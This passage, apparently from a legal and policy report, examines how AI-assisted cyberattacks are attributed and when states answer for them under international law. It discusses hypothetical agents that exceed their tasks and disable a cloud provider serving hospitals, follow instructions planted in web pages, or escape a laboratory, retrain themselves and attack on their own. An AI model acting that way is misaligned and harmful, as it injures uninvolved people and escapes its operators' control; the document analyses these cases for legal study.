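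The standard of proof stays the same when AI tools analyze the evidence. Chen and colleagues note that somebody still has to justify each step from the evidence to the conclusion, which may be difficult if a model's result comes without an explanation that others can verify.

### How little evidence reaches the public

Outsiders can rarely combine independent clues, because most of what they know about an attack comes from one organization. *AI Hacking Incidents* (2026), a public dataset, lists 289 reported attacks between January 2023 and 17 November 2026 in which the attackers used AI or are credibly suspected of using it.

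| Who reported the attack | Attacks | Share |
|---|---|---|
| One independent publisher | 201 | 70% |
| Two or more independent publishers | 57 | 20% |
| Only an incident database | 31 | 11% |

An attribution from a single publisher may still be right. A model provider can have logs that nobody else can see, as Anthropic did for GTG-1002, but outsiders then cannot check its conclusion. Attributions from two publishers may not be independent if both examined the same server or relied on the same leaked files.

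The dataset also grades the evidence that AI was involved. It classes 146 cases as confirmed, usually because a provider, victim, government or lead investigator had direct evidence such as recovered prompts. Another 110 are strong, meaning a credible security firm or agency inferred AI use from traces such as the style of the code. The remaining 33 are only suspected. A confirmed case may still have no known culprit, because the grades don't measure how well anyone has identified the attacker. The AI model is also unnamed in 170 of the 289 cases.

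The number of entries in the dataset rose from 80 in 2025 to 177 in the first ten and a half months of 2026. The dataset counts only published cases, so some of that increase may come from more thorough reporting. Attackers who leave servers open, or who use providers that publish reports, are probably overrepresented. Investigators should therefore be careful about using the dataset to set their starting odds.

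### When a state answers for an attack

Even identifying an attacker with certainty does not settle who is legally responsible. Chen and colleagues distinguish technical attribution, which establishes where an attack came from and how it worked, from political attribution, in which a government makes a public accusation. Legal attribution makes an act count as a state's own. A victim needs it before taking countermeasures, which are steps against the responsible state that would otherwise be unlawful.

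The act must also breach an obligation to another state, such as the ban on using force. Lawyers generally regard Stuxnet as a use of force because it physically damaged centrifuges, as Samuli Haataja notes in a chapter of Liivoja and Väljataga's *Autonomous Cyber Capabilities under International Law* (2021). An agent that quietly copies government documents may break the victim state's criminal law without clearly breaching an international obligation.

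The International Law Commission, a United Nations body of legal experts, set out the main rules on attribution in its *Draft articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts, with commentaries* (2001). Courts and governments treat most of the articles as customary law, which binds states even though the articles are not a treaty.

| Article | Whose acts count as the state's | If they go beyond their orders |
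|---|---|---|
| 4 | State organs, such as armies and intelligence agencies | The state still answers if they acted in an official capacity |
| 5 | Private bodies that the law empowers to do government work | The same |
| 8 | People acting on a state's instructions, or under its direction or control | The state answers, on one common reading, only for acts incidental to the task |
| 11 | Anyone whose conduct the state later acknowledges and adopts as its own | The state answers for whatever it adopts |

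Article 7 covers organs and empowered bodies that exceed their authority. Without it, a government could escape responsibility by claiming that its officers had disobeyed.

Lawyers argue most about control. In a 1986 case on US support for the Contra rebels in Nicaragua, the International Court of Justice required "effective control", which means control over the particular operation that broke the law. Training, money and intelligence were not enough. In 1999 the war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia applied a looser test of "overall control" to organised armed groups, under which a state has to support a group and help plan or coordinate its activities. Chen and colleagues report that some scholars prefer the looser test for cyberattacks, where states often hide behind proxies, but find that the law has not yet adopted it. Even under that test, loosely connected hackers might not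 count as an organised group.

A captured agent could provide evidence of effective control. The Tallinn Manual, an influential expert guide to international law in cyberspace, says such control includes the power both to start activities and to order them to stop. If an agent accepted a stop command only from a government's server, that would be good evidence that the government controlled it. A harness written by a government would be much weaker evidence, because supplying a tool does not amount to control over how others use it.

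### A state agent that exceeds its task

The Irregular Warfare Initiative warns that a model sent to break into one network might unexpectedly attack a third party, such as the target's cloud provider. Suppose a military unit orders an agent to copy files from a foreign ministry. The agent goes through the ministry's cloud provider and disables servers there, which cuts off several hospitals in another country.

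The unit is a state organ, so its acts count as the state's. Haataja argues that the test for exceeding authority applies to the officer who used the software, not to the software. The officer was acting officially, so the state is responsible for the damage even if nobody ordered or foresaw it. The commission's articles require intent only where the obligation does, so lack of intent is a defence to only some breaches.

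The state would not be responsible if the officer had used the agent for purely private ends. Haataja imagines an official who alters Stuxnet so that it also sabotages a competitor of the official's family business. But the victim would see an attack made with a government's tools and servers, and would have little reason to think it served private ends.

Responsibility is less clear if the government hired a contractor without giving it any legal powers. Under the Tallinn Manual, the state is responsible for unauthorized acts that were incidental to the job. This rule would probably cover an agent that spreads to another country's network because the contractor set its limits carelessly. If the contractor used the agent to collect ransoms for itself, the state would not be responsible. Chen and colleagues take a narrower view, that a state isn't responsible for private actors who go beyond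 its instructions.

This difference matters more for agents than for human contractors. An operator often gives an agent a goal and leaves the method open, so it is hard to say which steps exceed its instructions. If the order was "get these files by any available route", it arguably included breaking into the cloud provider. The system prompt and session logs would therefore be legal as well as technical evidence.

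### Whether autonomy breaks the link

Haataja thinks a state remains responsible for what its autonomous systems do, because people exercise control in advance when they program and release a system, and software can act only within its programming. Even if a country gave software agents legal personality, they would still be linked to the people who created them. Pacholska similarly concludes that military AI makes it harder to hold individuals responsible but creates no unique difficulties for holding states responsible.

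The Lieber Institute's *The Impact of AI-Enabled Capabilities on the Application of International Law* (2026) describes a November 2025 workshop where legal and technical experts debated whether existing law is sufficient for cyber operations that use AI. Some participants argued that it generally is, because AI changes the scale of these operations without producing new kinds of effects. Others thought the technology was developing too quickly and unpredictably for lawyers to be confident of that. The workshop report concluded that the existing rules still apply.

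Chen and colleagues are more cautious, saying that automation can obscure the human agency on which state responsibility has traditionally depended. Csernatoni and Pawlak accept that states remain responsible for the operations they deploy, but expect that victims will find it much harder to prove and enforce that responsibility if an agent chooses its own targets or escalates an attack. The Australian Army Research Centre's *Autonomous cyber capabilities and international law* similarly finds that the core legal issues are not new, but autonomy makes them more complex and increases the risk of breaches.

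Most of this disagreement is about proof, since few of these lawyers would let a state escape responsibility just because its software made a decision. But Haataja's argument about programming is weaker for current agents than for the systems it was based on. Stuxnet followed fixed instructions. Mayhem, which won a US government hacking contest in 2016, used tactics that often surprised its developers, but it always pursued the goal they had set. Agents built on language models can form goals of their own or follow instructions a stranger has planted in a web page.

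Criminals might use such instructions to redirect a military agent against a bank. The officer who launched the agent would still have been acting officially, which favours holding the state responsible, but the attack would have served the criminals. The articles contain no specific rule for this. A tribunal might ask whether the military could have foreseen the hijacking and prevented it. International Law Blog's *Artificial Intelligence, Causation and State Responsibility in Cyberspace* (2026) notes that AI tools can model how an attack might spread through connected systems such as electricity and water. A state that has these tools will find it harder to claim that the damage was unforeseeable.

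Individuals may escape responsibility even when a state does not. In another chapter of Liivoja and Väljataga, Abhimanyu George Jain discusses the "responsibility gap" for war crimes, which arises because there may be no person with the guilty mind that the crime requires if software carries out the act. Jain thinks prosecutors can overcome this problem in some cases, and that in the rest it is better to hold the warring party responsible.

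### A criminal's agent that a state tolerates

If a gang runs an extortion agent from a country whose police know about it and do nothing, the attacks do not count as the government's own, because the government did not instruct or control the gang. Chen and colleagues state that harbouring, tolerating or encouraging hackers, or even giving them money or tools, is not enough to attribute their attacks to a state under Article 8.

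The government could become responsible later by adopting the attacks. The usual example is the seizure of the US embassy in Tehran in 1979, which militants began and Iran's leaders then endorsed and prolonged. The government has to identify the conduct and clearly accept it as its own, so praising the hackers would not be enough. The Tallinn Manual suggests that a state might also adopt a gang's operation by using its own cyber forces to protect it from the victim's attempts to stop it.

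A victim can also accuse the government of breaching its duty of due diligence, which requires a state not to knowingly let others use its territory to violate another state's rights. In the Corfu Channel case, the court held Albania responsible for damage to British warships because it must have known about the mines in its waters and gave no warning. The state is then responsible for its failure to act, not for the attack itself, and this distinction affects what the victim can demand.

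Governments disagree about whether this duty binds them in cyberspace. Germany and the Netherlands treat it as law. Britain has said there is not yet enough state practice to establish a specific rule, and New Zealand was also unconvinced when it published its position. The Sino-European report also shows a difference in emphasis. Its European authors maintain that a state must at least stop an ongoing wrongful operation that comes from or passes through its infrastructure. Its Chinese authors stress a 2015 UN report, which said that an attack's origin in a country may not be enough to attribute it to that state, and they infer that the accuser has to supply the evidence.

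Some writers want to reverse the burden of proof and make the country an attack came from show that it was not responsible. That country would often have better access to the relevant servers. Chen and colleagues find no such rule in current law. The rule would also help attackers who use false flags, because they could rent a server in almost any country and force that country to defend itself against the accusation.

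Agents make the duty of due diligence harder to apply. A warning to a foreign government cannot stop an attack that takes 13 minutes, so the duty matters mainly for long campaigns and for agents that are likely to attack again. The harness, the model and the operator may also be in three different countries. Each government might be able to stop part of the operation, but the model provider's government may not know about the attack until the victim asks for help.

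### An agent that nobody controls

The law firm Alston & Bird (2026) points out that apparently no one started the Hugging Face attack with malicious intent or directed it step by step. OpenAI is a private company, and nothing suggests that the US government instructed it or controlled its agents, so the attack would not count as an act of the United States. The company might still face claims under national law.

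A criminal conviction would be harder to obtain. The law professor Ryan Calo, quoted by the Tech Policy Lab, thinks a company or individual would have to be at least reckless. But he says that proving a similar incident was foreseeable "shouldn't be so hard now that it's begun to happen". Each published case therefore makes it harder for later developers to claim they could not have foreseen such an incident.

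On Haataja's reasoning, a state would remain responsible for an agent that escaped from its military laboratory, because its officials built and ran the agent. This is convincing if the agent attacks a foreign network an hour after it escapes, but less so if it survives for two years, retrains itself and attacks for reasons unrelated to its original task, since the link between the officials' decisions and the harm would be much weaker. If investigators cannot identify the builder, the only states they can hold responsible may be those that knowingly let the agent run on computers in their territory.

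Csernatoni and Pawlak warn that failures of control could turn tools into semi-independent attackers that are difficult to attribute, redirect or shut down. In a crisis, a government could easily blame a rival state for such an attack. Suppose two countries are close to war when an agent escapes from a laboratory in the first country and shuts down part of the second's power grid. The model, harness and servers would all point to the first country, just as they would if its leaders had ordered the attack.

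The technical clues are about equally likely under either of these two explanations (a likelihood ratio of about 1), so they would barely change officials' initial estimate of which is true. In a crisis, officials would probably already suspect the rival's leaders. Yet the two explanations call for very different responses, as RAND's exercises showed.

The agent's instructions and session logs would be the evidence most likely to show whether it had escaped or been ordered to attack, but the rival would have them. To prove that the attack was an accident, the rival's government would have to give secret military records to an enemy and convince it that they were genuine. The victim would need to check them against its own network records or a captured copy of the agent.
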